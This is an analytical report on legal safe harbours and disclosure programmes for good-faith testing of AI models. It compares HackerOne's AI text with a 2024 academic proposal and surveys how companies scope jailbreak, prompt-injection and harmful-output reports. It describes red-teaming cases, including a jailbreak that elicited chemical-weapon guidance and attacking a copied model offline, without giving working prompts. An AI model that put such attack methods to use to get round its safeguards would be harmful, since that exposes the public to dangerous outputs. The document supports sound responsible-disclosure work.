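Under an alternative scheme, universities or non-profit organisations would vet researchers, grant them access, and be accountable for misuse by the people they approved. Longpre and colleagues cite as a precedent the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. They acknowledge that the scheme could fail if AI companies picked only a few partners or kept out their critics.

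A company that adopts HackerOne's text can still close the insulin researcher's account on the day she sends the prompt. She could reasonably argue that the prompt was not a breach, because the company exempted her research from its usage policy. But an automated filter can't identify her as a researcher, and the text doesn't require anyone to hear her argument. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the people behind the 2024 proposal noted that limits on how fast an account can send requests may also impede a safety evaluation.

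One plausible reason for the omission is that HackerOne wrote for many kinds of customers, including banks, airlines and carmakers. An account matters less to someone testing an airline's booking assistant than to someone whose whole research programme depends on one company's model. A model provider also has reason to quickly cut off anyone who appears to want instructions for a weapon. However, Walmart promises not to suspend or terminate the accounts of researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and the insurer State Farm has promised not to revoke access. These examples show that lawyers can accept such a clause, but an AI company might take on more risk by adopting one, because neither Walmart nor State Farm has to worry that a customer's login could be used to produce dangerous material.

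The proposal's check on institutional affiliation would favour universities, and an independent artist like Reid Southen, whose suspensions by Midjourney helped motivate the paper, might fail it. Longpre and colleagues also say that others may disagree with them about whether the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse, and that the question needs more evidence.

It had some early effect. OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope of both terms ambiguous. They also noted that Cohere, another AI developer, allowed deliberate attacks on its system if the tester reported the harmful outputs, but made no explicit legal promise.

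### Five acts under the text

The table applies both texts to five acts, on the assumption that the company has adopted the wording unchanged, owns the system and lists it in its programme, and that the tester takes ordinary care. No court has interpreted either text in such a case, so the entries are interpretations based on the wording alone.

| Act | HackerOne's AI text | Longpre and colleagues' 2024 proposal |
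|---|---|---|
| Finding a jailbreak and reporting it | Covered, except for the account | Covered, including the account |
| Testing for bias against people who are not users | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Finding nothing and never reporting the test | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Copying a model's behaviour to study it | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Publishing a working jailbreak before a fix | Uncovered | Uncovered until the agreed period ends |

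The insulin test, a jailbreak reported to the company, fits HackerOne's definition closely. The researcher is looking for an unintended outcome, nobody follows the bad advice, and the company receives a transcript while its programme is open. If the company excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, it could decline to pay her or close the report without action. The safe harbour would probably still apply, because HackerOne tied the promise about bypassing safeguards to the system in scope, not to the type of flaw.

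Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applications. A researcher gives the tool pairs of identical CVs under different names and finds that it ranks some names lower. Biased rankings are an unintended outcome, so her research satisfies the first half of HackerOne's definition. The difficulty is that she wants to protect the applicants, who don't use the tool. The condition about avoiding harm mentions "individuals or the public", but the condition about using the results mentions only the system and "those who use" it.

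She could argue that a tool that discriminates is not a safe system, or that applicants use it when they upload their CVs. Either argument might succeed, but a company embarrassed by her findings could contest both. The Gold Standard has the same limit, which makes more sense for a security flaw in a device, where the owner is usually the person at risk. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect research that uncovers any flaw in a system, and an adopter could provide most of that protection by adding "or those affected by it" to HackerOne's sentence.

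Suppose the insulin researcher tries two hundred prompts, gets sound advice from the chatbot each time, and reports nothing. The opening sentence of HackerOne's text authorises all good-faith AI research, reported or not. The specific promises, including the exemption from the terms of service, apply only to reported research. She therefore has a good answer to an anti-hacking claim but a much weaker one to a claim for breach of contract.

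Nobody is likely to sue over two hundred harmless answers, but the reporting condition still matters because a tester does not know at the start what she will find, so she works without the full protection until she submits a report. HackerOne warns in its own guide that if protection depends on terms a tester accepts when she submits a report, the status of her earlier work is uncertain. Making protection depend on the report itself creates much the same uncertainty. She can avoid the problem by sending the company a short note of what she tried. The 2024 proposal would require her to report only the vulnerabilities she discovered, and here there were none.

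**Copying a model's behaviour.** A researcher can collect thousands of a chatbot's answers and train a small model to imitate it. She can then attack the copy on her own computer as often as she likes, and try whatever works on the original. HackerOne's text counts training and duplicating an AI system as possible bad faith if the aim is "to create a competing product or service", which is not her aim. But a lawyer for the chatbot's company could make the strained but possible argument that this condition applies only to "duplicating", so that training a copy is suspect for any purpose.

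Whether the definition covers her also depends on her purpose. Using the copy to look for jailbreaks is investigating a flaw, but using it to study how the chatbot organises medical knowledge may not be. Releasing the copy to the public would weaken her position, since a competitor could build on it. Longpre and colleagues did not settle the matter either, and listed companies' worries about intellectual property among the problems for future work. She therefore has good reason to write to the company first.

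**Publishing before a fix.** HackerOne's text has no rule on publication, so the tester has to work from the general conditions. If she posts the insulin prompt while it still works on the chatbot, she has not designed her conduct to avoid harm to the public. If she publishes only a warning that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin, it is less clear whether she meets the conditions, because the warning may protect users. The company's programme may have its own rule, such as Anthropic's requirement to wait for written confirmation.

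A further problem remains after the fix. HackerOne defines good-faith research as "accessing or using an AI system", which does not include publishing an article. The promise not to sue over research may therefore not cover claims for defamation or revealing a trade secret. The ninety-day convention in the 2024 proposal at least gives the tester a date for publishing, which is useful with jailbreaks because a company may never be able to say that it has fixed one completely.

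### Who has adopted it

Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne turns the Gold Standard on by default for every new programme, but an administrator has to select the AI text on the settings page, which marks it as recommended. An organisation can use either text alone or both, and its programme page then shows a badge and the wording. To remove the AI text, the administrator has to go through HackerOne's staff.

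Adopting the text does not change a programme's scope, so a company could display the AI badge while listing only its website and payment system. A tester would then have a general authorisation but no sign that anyone wanted reports about the chatbot. Organisations also decide which flaws they will consider, and a safe harbour does not stop them from rejecting a report. GitLab was one of the first organisations to adopt the Gold Standard. On 20 January 2026, the day HackerOne launched the AI text, GitLab announced that prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to an AI system, was out of scope for its bounty unless it led to some further harm.

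An organisation gains more than goodwill among testers. HackerOne says clear authorisation may help an organisation distinguish research from a data breach that it would have to report under some privacy laws. HackerOne also expects customers, and perhaps regulators, to start looking for the badge. In return, the organisation promises not to sue over a range of conduct that nobody can list in advance. A company that now reserves the right to judge good faith by itself would have to consider giving up that right.

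There is little public evidence of adoption. At the 2022 launch, HackerOne named GitLab, Yahoo and the travel search company KAYAK among the first adopters of the Gold Standard. In its 2026 release, HackerOne named no adopters of the AI text. It listed Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others only as customers.

Anthropic had apparently not adopted the shared AI text by May 2026. In the 7 May record of its public bug bounty policy, the fields for the AI text and the Gold Standard were both empty, and the policy has Anthropic's own safe harbour instead. The record for the disclosure programme it had closed (Anthropic, 2026) had the Gold Standard switched on, but the field for the AI text was again empty. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment when it reported on the launch, and neither had responded by publication.

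Kara Sprague reports in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of programmes with AI systems in scope doubled in two years, and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222 per cent. Those figures do not measure adoption of the safe harbour, because a programme can list an AI system without switching the text on. More than half of the two-year period also probably fell before the text existed. For now, a tester who wants its protection has to look for the badge on each programme's page.

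## How much friction does a common text remove?

A common text probably saves careful testers some reading, and it may reassure people who would otherwise avoid testing a system. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI testing. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary security research, where fear of legal action clearly stops some work, although active testers complain more about slow replies and unclear scope than about legal risk.

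### What researchers give up

A chilling effect occurs when people drop useful research, or keep the results to themselves, because they fear the consequences. It is hard to study because abandoned projects leave nothing to count. So for *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had run into legal risk in the UK or the US, along with eight lawyers and other professionals who had helped thousands of researchers. The 36 researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post on the blog of disclose.io, which offers free safe-harbour templates.

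Some of the researchers had abandoned projects or left a whole area of research. One had withdrawn a talk. Others had found vulnerabilities and told nobody, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Stockpiling makes a researcher a target for anyone who wants to use the unfixed vulnerabilities, and three participants said they had received offers of life-changing money for the vulnerabilities and their silence. One admitted thinking about it before deciding not to sell.

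Participants named contract law as a source of risk more often than any other, ahead of the CFAA, US copyright law and defamation. Summarising the study in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) explain that essential research often involves possible breaches of a system's terms of service. The insulin researcher faces the same risk, which is the one HackerOne's text handles best.

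A legal threat can do damage even if no lawsuit follows. One participant, threatened over research done in graduate school, was too frightened to eat and lost weight. A lawyer told the interviewers that companies often back down as soon as a lawyer replies for the researcher. If many threats are this weak, a published promise might stop some of them with little effort, since the tester could quote it in her first reply.

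Park and Thomas looked for people with experience of legal risk, so they can describe what fear does but not how many researchers it affects. They say their data do not allow quantitative comparison. The disclose.io post says stockpiling happens "at scale", which a study of 36 people cannot establish. Park and Thomas also recommend disclose.io to companies as a source of help, so it has an interest in the matter. AI appears in the summary only as a tool that has made software flaws faster to find.

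*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a pilot survey by two journalists who cover security, provides a little more data. It received 112 responses, 90 from researchers and 22 from journalists. Of the researchers, 52 per cent had received a legal threat. Of all respondents, 69 per cent said that they or their employer had received one, and 8 per cent of that group reported a lawsuit. Of the people who received a legal threat, 63 per cent did not retract or change their work, so over a third presumably did.

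These percentages probably overstate how common threats are. Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey on their own sites and on social media as a survey about threats, so people who had received threats had more reason to answer. They were a little surprised that 23 per cent of respondents had never received any. They also found that fear of threats had affected the work of 44 per cent of respondents, but the question covered threats from criminals as well as from lawyers, and a safe harbour would not deter criminals.

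Some survey respondents retracted because their employer decided not to risk a lawsuit. Park and Thomas's participants had mixed experiences with university lawyers, whose job, one participant said, is to protect the university. A tester may therefore have to convince an institution as well as herself. A familiar text might make that easier, although neither study tested this.

Neither the interviews nor the survey gives a count of legal threats over tests of AI models. The disclose.io archive *Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026. The twelve most recent go back to July 2021, and none concerns a test of an AI model. In one, a court fined a German programmer €3,000 after he reported a security hole. In another, police investigated four students in Malta after they emailed a company about flaws in its timetabling app.

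### AI testers and their accounts

The evidence specific to AI is mostly about losing access. Midjourney was responsible for more of the account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues knew of in 2024 than any other company. They drew on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues to describe the effects.

Many researchers reportedly wait for somebody else to go first and then go no further than that person did without penalty. Some choose milder attacks, such as testing with text when images or tool use would reveal more. Others share a finding only with close contacts, so the public learns of it late and other researchers cannot reproduce it.

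Longpre and colleagues also observed that much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models and on OpenAI's. Researchers could download Llama and attack it on their own computers, with no account to lose. This is more persuasive than a report of how researchers feel, because it concerns what they chose to study. But it does not show that fear was the cause, because a downloaded model also lets researchers look inside it, which many of them need to do anyway.

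The group acknowledged that its sample was skewed because it left out people who had been too worried to start safety research or had no access. That could make the problem look smaller than it was. But the group was also arguing for a safe harbour, and its members may have remembered the bad experiences best, which could make the problem look larger.

Some of the evidence from ordinary security research should apply to someone testing a chatbot, since she faces the same kinds of contract and the same statutes. However, if her main fear is suspension, HackerOne's text addresses a lesser worry.

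### The saving in reading time

Suppose a tester wants to try the insulin prompt on chatbots run by 20 organisations, each with its own programme. For each programme, she spends two hours on the legal text and one hour on the scope list, which sets out the systems and kinds of flaw that the programme accepts. In this invented example, a common text would save her time on the legal text but not on the scope lists.

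| Organisations using the common text | Legal reading | Scope reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours |
| 2 | 38 hours | 20 hours | 58 hours |
| 10 | 22 hours | 20 hours | 42 hours |
| All 20 | 2 hours | 20 hours | 22 hours |

She has to read the common text once, so the first organisation to adopt it saves her no time, and each later one saves her two hours. If *k* of *n* organisations use the common text, and *k* is at least 1, her total is 2(*n* − *k* + 1) + *n* hours. The time she spends reading scopes stays the same, because each organisation still decides for itself what it wants tested. If all 20 organisations adopt the text, reading scopes takes 20 of her 22 hours.

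The saving therefore depends on wide adoption and on testers working across many programmes, since a researcher who studies a single chatbot reads one legal text with or without a common standard.

Two hours per legal text may also be too high an estimate. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, found that the rules of programmes on HackerOne averaged 481 words, which most people can read in about two minutes. The language was fairly hard, usually requiring some college education, but the rules would still not take two hours to read. If the tester in the example needed only ten minutes for each legal text, she would spend 23 hours and 20 minutes without a common text and 20 hours and 10 minutes with full adoption, saving just over three hours.

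The longer estimate makes more sense if she also reads each company's terms of service and usage policy and works out how they interact with the safe harbour. HackerOne's text should let her skip those documents, but its exemption is vague enough that a cautious tester might read them anyway. She would also lose most of the saving if adopters added their own exceptions, because she would have to check every copy for changes.

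### Reliance, signals and drafting

For someone who consults a lawyer, getting legal advice is probably a bigger burden than reading the text. Participants in Park and Thomas's study recommended seeking that advice early, especially for riskier projects. A lawyer has to give 20 opinions on 20 different texts, but one opinion on a common text would serve for all its adopters, apart from differences in scope. Lawyers would also learn the common text's weak points and could warn clients about them. Their advice would still involve some guesswork, since no court has interpreted HackerOne's AI text.

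A common text might also help as a signal. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, interviewed 24 bug hunters, who look for flaws in return for bounties. Two of them valued a safe harbour partly because it showed that the company did not regard hackers as criminals. A badge with the same meaning on every programme page would show this at a glance, provided testers learn what it covers. One hunter believed that every programme on HackerOne already included a safe harbour and saw no need to check. The AI text is optional, so it would be a mistake to assume that every programme includes it.

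Small organisations might gain more from a common text than testers do. A company with three engineers and no lawyer can hardly draft a promise that deals with anti-hacking law, copyright and its own terms of service. It can more easily pay someone to check a finished one. This could matter to many companies. Akgul and colleagues noted that the two largest bounty platforms hosted about 3,300 programmes worldwide, when the US alone had more than 10,000 software publishers.

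If cheaper drafting led some companies without a programme to start one, testers would gain permission they previously lacked, which would help them more than saving a few hours of reading. But a small company would still need to choose a scope and find somebody to read the reports, so the drafting may not be what has deterred it.

### Do clearer rules bring more reports?

The most relevant statistics are old. In January 2016 Laszka and colleagues collected the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne and compared them with the number of bugs each programme had resolved. Programmes with longer rules had resolved more bugs, as had those with a clause on legal action, duplicate reports (two people reporting the same flaw) or public disclosure.

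They then ran a regression on the 54 programmes with enough data, to estimate how much each feature matters while holding the others constant. When the length of the rules was the only feature included, every extra 100 words went with about 18 more resolved bugs. After they accounted for average bounty, programme age and the popularity of the company's website, the figure halved to about nine. When they also included the individual clauses, it fell to about one, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

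In that last version, a programme with a legal clause had resolved about 23 more bugs than a similar one without, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 fewer to nearly 80 more. Clauses on duplicates and on public disclosure were more reliably associated with larger differences, of about 47 and 60 more bugs. This is mildly discouraging for HackerOne's AI text, which is a legal clause and has no rule on publication.

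It is a weak test of safe harbours, though. Laszka and colleagues counted any statement about when a company might or might not sue, so a threat to sue rule-breakers counted the same as a promise not to sue people who followed the rules. The data also come from seven years before companies began publishing anything about testing chatbots.

Even the stronger associations do not show that a company would receive more reports if it rewrote its rules. Laszka and colleagues suggest that an organisation with long rules may be putting more effort into its relations with testers. Long rules may also reflect a wide scope, which gives testers more to find. A busy programme might also end up with longer rules because it adds a clause whenever testers keep asking the same question.

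In a survey that Akgul and colleagues conducted mainly in 2020, 159 bug hunters rated 54 factors. The researchers turned the ratings into a score for each factor. If one factor has score *a* and another has score *b*, the estimated chance that a hunter rates the first above the second is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Among 15 reasons for choosing a programme, scope ranked first with a score of 0.156. A legal safe harbour ranked fifth with 0.098, behind rewards, the table of payments and familiarity with the technology. By the formula, a hunter would prefer scope to safe harbour only about 61 per cent of the time. Safe harbour ranked above the programme's reputation, and well above whether the programme allowed public disclosure.

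Bug hunters rated slow or missing replies as the worst of 16 challenges, with a score of 0.130. Fear of legal threats scored 0.028, the second lowest. A hunter would rank slow or missing replies above legal threats about 82 per cent of the time. Unclear scope was the third worst challenge, and ten of the 24 interviewees recalled frustrating experiences with vague or outdated scopes.

The same people who wanted a safe harbour had little fear of legal threats, plausibly because most of them worked in programmes where they already felt safe. Sixteen of the interviewees called programmes without a safe harbour risky, and six would not consider joining one. The low score for legal threats could mean that safe harbours are working, or that threats against bounty hunters are rare regardless, as one interviewee said.

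Akgul and colleagues also surveyed only active hunters, and they acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't. The survey would have missed someone who gave up because of a lawyer's letter, for example. Outside testers of AI models may have more in common with the people missed than with the hunters surveyed, because they often work without any programme that invites them.

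The hunters ranked standardised rules from the platform sixth among 13 useful features. This is the survey item closest to a common text, but it covered how platforms define scope, rewards and severity, not legal promises.

Little has been published since HackerOne launched the AI text in January 2026. The rise in AI vulnerability reports that the company announced probably happened mostly before the launch, and no published comparison between adopters and other organisations seems to exist yet.

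### How to find out

Simply comparing the number of reports an adopter received before and after adopting the text would be misleading, because reports of AI flaws are rising anyway. More companies are releasing AI products, and testers have better tools for finding flaws.

Suppose an adopter received 10 valid reports of AI flaws in the six months before adoption and 20 in the six months after. Suppose also that similar organisations without the text went from 10 to 16 over the same year. Six of the adopter's ten extra reports would then match the general trend, and at most four could be the effect of the text. (These numbers are invented too.)

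Even those four might have another cause. A company that adopts an AI safe harbour has probably been thinking about AI testing already, and might add its chatbot to the scope or raise its bounties in the same month. A fair comparison would have to use programmes whose scope and payments stayed the same, or at least record when they changed. If organisations adopted at different times, researchers could also check whether reports rose after each adoption date or at every organisation at once.

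Early adopters may also be unrepresentative. GitLab and Yahoo, among the first to adopt HackerOne's older Gold Standard, already ran large programmes, and testers might respond differently to an unknown company with the same badge. HackerOne could reduce this problem by inviting a random half of its customers to adopt the text first. It presumably also has the dates when customers switched on the Gold Standard from late 2022, which would allow a study of ordinary security reports now.

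Such a study should count the different people who submit a valid report and the flaws that the company fixes. These are closer to what a safe harbour is meant to change than the total number of reports, since a badge might attract many worthless ones. None of these counts would capture tests that people decided not to run. Measuring those would require surveying researchers before and after, including those who have never submitted anything, about which systems they avoided and why.

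### The unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, found a universal jailbreak that worked on a model from xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). The company's bounty programme excluded problems with the model's behaviour and asked people to email them to a safety address. He did so and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

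Barton-Cooper tells the story in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), written with the head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. It is his own account, and he does not say whether the company fixed the jailbreak without telling him. Still, legal fear did not stop him from running the test, finding the flaw and reporting it to the address the company had given.

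If xAI had adopted HackerOne's text, Barton-Cooper would have had permission for the test and a promise that the company would not sue him. He might well have received the same automated reply, since the safe harbour does not require adopters to answer testers. HackerOne's separate *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* sets the baseline for a programme at a first response from a human within three business days, and an automated acknowledgement does not count.

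Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe several other obstacles that a common legal text would leave in place. They found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to weapons, that route was a bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement. Google relied on in-product reporting tools, such as a thumbs-down button, which gave testers no way to explain how a jailbreak worked.

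The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many of them, but he and Barton-Cooper say companies still dispute how serious a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect some developers would rather not acknowledge a report at all, because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence.

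Non-disclosure agreements probably deter some people whom a safe harbour would attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought that signing a non-disclosure agreement in this field was "a lot to ask". Testers choose to accept the agreement as a contract, so a safe harbour elsewhere on the company's website would not necessarily release them from it.

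Companies can remove these obstacles one at a time. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. The channel pays nothing and does not cover other kinds of harm, but anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement, and testers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

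Barton-Cooper and Gleave still think legal fear matters. Seven months after HackerOne launched its text, they wrote that researchers may not feel safe reporting a jailbreak, because usage policies forbid the probing that produces one and existing safe harbours may not clearly apply. A better reporting channel would not solve that problem. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes between testers and software companies since 1988. Somebody who uses it after an unauthorised test may still be reporting her own breach of contract.

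## Do organisations agree on which AI tests are in scope?

Organisations mostly disagree on which AI tests are in scope. All the companies whose rules address AI flaws that expose other people's data want reports of those flaws. Companies are split over whether harmful answers are in scope, and most of the few that mention jailbreaks exclude them. The great majority of AI companies have published nothing about AI flaws.

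The best evidence comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025), which collected the disclosure rules of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI in them.

### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues took their sample from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI-related categories. The sample includes makers of large models, companies that build applications on them, and sellers of data-science tools. It leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, such as pharmacies or airlines, so we can infer little about them from the results.

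The researchers looked for each company's disclosure policy in the contact files that websites publish for security reports, on the main bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site. They found 168 policies, some of them only an email address and a few lines of text. They found no reporting channel at the other 96 companies, or 36 per cent. A few of these may have had one that the researchers missed, but a tester with a flaw to report would probably have missed it too.

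They then sorted the text of each policy into 15 standard parts, such as scope, prohibited actions and safe harbour, and searched for passages about AI. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. To check the labelling, two researchers separately labelled 100 of the 422 relevant passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

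Model providers were the most forthcoming. About half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8 per cent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. The gap probably reflects how much effort companies put into their policies, since those that mentioned AI were also more likely to have almost every other part. These percentages imply that roughly 54 companies, only about a fifth of the whole sample, promised testers any legal protection. A safe-harbour clause does not necessarily cover AI testing, as Anthropic's disclosure policy shows.

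The table gives the number of times that companies placed the main types of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data the tester should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning the data a model learns from | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
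| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up claims) | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers. Three companies out of 264 explicitly wanted reports of jailbreaks, and eight explicitly did not.

Security flaws of the kind that existed before AI are almost always in scope, and so is model extraction, probably because it threatens the company's own intellectual property. Companies are least receptive to reports of faults in what the model says. The insulin researcher could report her finding as either a jailbreak or a harmful output, and companies are noticeably more willing to consider reports of harmful outputs.

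When a company calls a test out of scope, it may be forbidding the test, or it may only be declining to pay for the report or to read it. Most companies do not say which they mean, but an earlier version of OpenAI's bounty policy did. OpenAI offered no reward for reports about model behaviour and would not take them through its bounty platform, but it promised safe-harbour protection for research on model behaviour that followed the policy.

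Piao and colleagues also could not see the scopes of private programmes, and their study covers policies only up to August 2025, before HackerOne launched its AI text. A company whose policy does not mention AI may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt-injection flaw in its agent even though its policy does not mention such flaws. The study counted 115 companies that did not mention AI, more than the 46 that clarified how they handle AI flaws or the 103 that refused AI reports or had no channel.

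### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Eight companies excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable impact on security. Google, for example, reasoned that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a good argument when someone has tricked a chatbot into swearing, but a poor one when the chatbot gives instructions for a chemical weapon, which could harm people outside the session. It does not quite work for the insulin test either. The researcher will not follow the advice, but a diabetic who says similar things might, and would be harmed even if the flaw affected only their own session.

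Seven companies regarded the behaviour as expected. The travel site Skyscanner called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Piao and colleagues' comparison with a spell-checker helps explain this view, since nobody expects one to refuse to correct the spelling of an abusive letter. But chatbot makers have chosen to take on more responsibility than spell-checker makers. A company that forbids its users to seek dangerous instructions, and trains its model to refuse such requests, has already decided that supplying the instructions is a fault.

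Five companies objected that the behaviour could not be reliably reproduced, which makes a report harder to check. OpenAI's requirement that attacks on agents be reproducible at least half the time is one way to deal with this.

OpenAI and Google both said they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI said that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google thought that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixes need long-term work, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

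Anthropic's experience in June 2026 supports both sides. After Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this took about two weeks, and the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than the previous safeguards did, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. So a company can often fix a particular jailbreak even though it can't prevent all of them, and that is enough to make a reporting programme worthwhile.

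Four companies judged the risk to be low and accepted it. GitHub described this as a trade-off between security and usability. That may well be right for a coding assistant that occasionally gives a silly answer, and an outsider is badly placed to second-guess that judgement.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, while only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The database depends heavily on news coverage, which favours visible failures over quietly fixed security holes, so the true mismatch may be smaller. The researchers recommend separate channels for reporting and tracking these problems, rather than arguing that companies should put them in scope.

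### Seven developers in 2024

In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues compared how seven leading developers treated outside testers. The table shows whether each company offered testers legal protection, described how it enforced its usage policy, gave users a reason when it acted against them, and let them appeal.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Described enforcement | Gave reasons | Allowed appeals |
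|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta | Security and privacy only | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Attacks allowed if reported, but no formal safe harbour | No | No | No |

No company did well in every column. Companies that protected "security" research also defined it somewhat differently. Meta's protection covered some attacks on its Llama 2 model, such as extracting its training data, but not attempts to make it say harmful things.

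### The position in late 2026

OpenAI now has the widest published scope of the big developers, spread over three programmes. Its security bounty covers conventional flaws, and in November 2026 the company raised the maximum reward to $172,000, including bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). Its Safety Bug Bounty covers misuse of AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and threats to accounts and the platform. Its biological programme pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak.

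OpenAI excludes some ordinary jailbreaks but not all. It rules out content-policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. SecurityWeek reports that flaws that could lead to material harm are in scope, including ways round protections against abuse. The insulin researcher could argue that advice to stop insulin is a demonstrable danger. OpenAI could answer that her finding has no discrete fix, or that bad medical advice is easy to find online. Whether her finding is in scope matters more since 20 November, when OpenAI's usage policy began to forbid unsolicited safety testing.

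As of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its public bug bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. It runs separate programmes for biological and cyber jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey of August 2026 found that the disclosure programmes at Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content. Yet Piao and colleagues classed Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively support AI reports. Both findings can hold because a company can invite reports of data theft through its AI products, and publish detailed guidance for them, while excluding jailbreaks.

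There are more programmes and much more money than in 2024. But the new programmes mainly concern AI agents, biological weapons and hacking, so a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice has gained little.

### Two kinds of jailbreak at Anthropic

Anthropic's biological programme began with invited researchers and now takes applications. Its non-disclosure agreement lets testers say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, or who else takes part.

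OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* sets similar terms. Testers must get the model to answer five biological questions with one prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. A non-disclosure agreement covers all their prompts, findings and communications with the company.

Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement, and testers are free to tell other affected companies what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic had to show the US government that it had a credible way to receive reports.

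That is plausible, but there is still a reason to treat the two subjects differently. If a cyber jailbreak leaks, defenders can patch the software it was used against, but they cannot protect people from a pathogen in the same way. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because publishing them would spoil the test for everyone else. But neither reason explains why a tester must stay silent about a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed, when a general description of it would help nobody build a weapon.

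Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. It would also let testers notify governments and other developers. Under the current terms, it is unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic gives people who report ordinary security flaws an explicit promise on this point.

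They also say that someone not accepted onto a bounty programme has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. That is a little too strong, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for submitting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. However, the form does not authorise the test that led to a report.

### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

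Scope often depends on severity. OpenAI asks for "material harm", and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. Anthropic applies an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion", so a tester cannot predict what a finding will be worth. Companies may fear that a published rubric would show attackers which information matters most. But they also benefit from low scores, since they like to report that their models withstood outside testing.

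Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish enough of the rubric for an expert in the subject to apply it. They would also let testers appeal to an independent expert, and have companies publish how often they overrule these experts.

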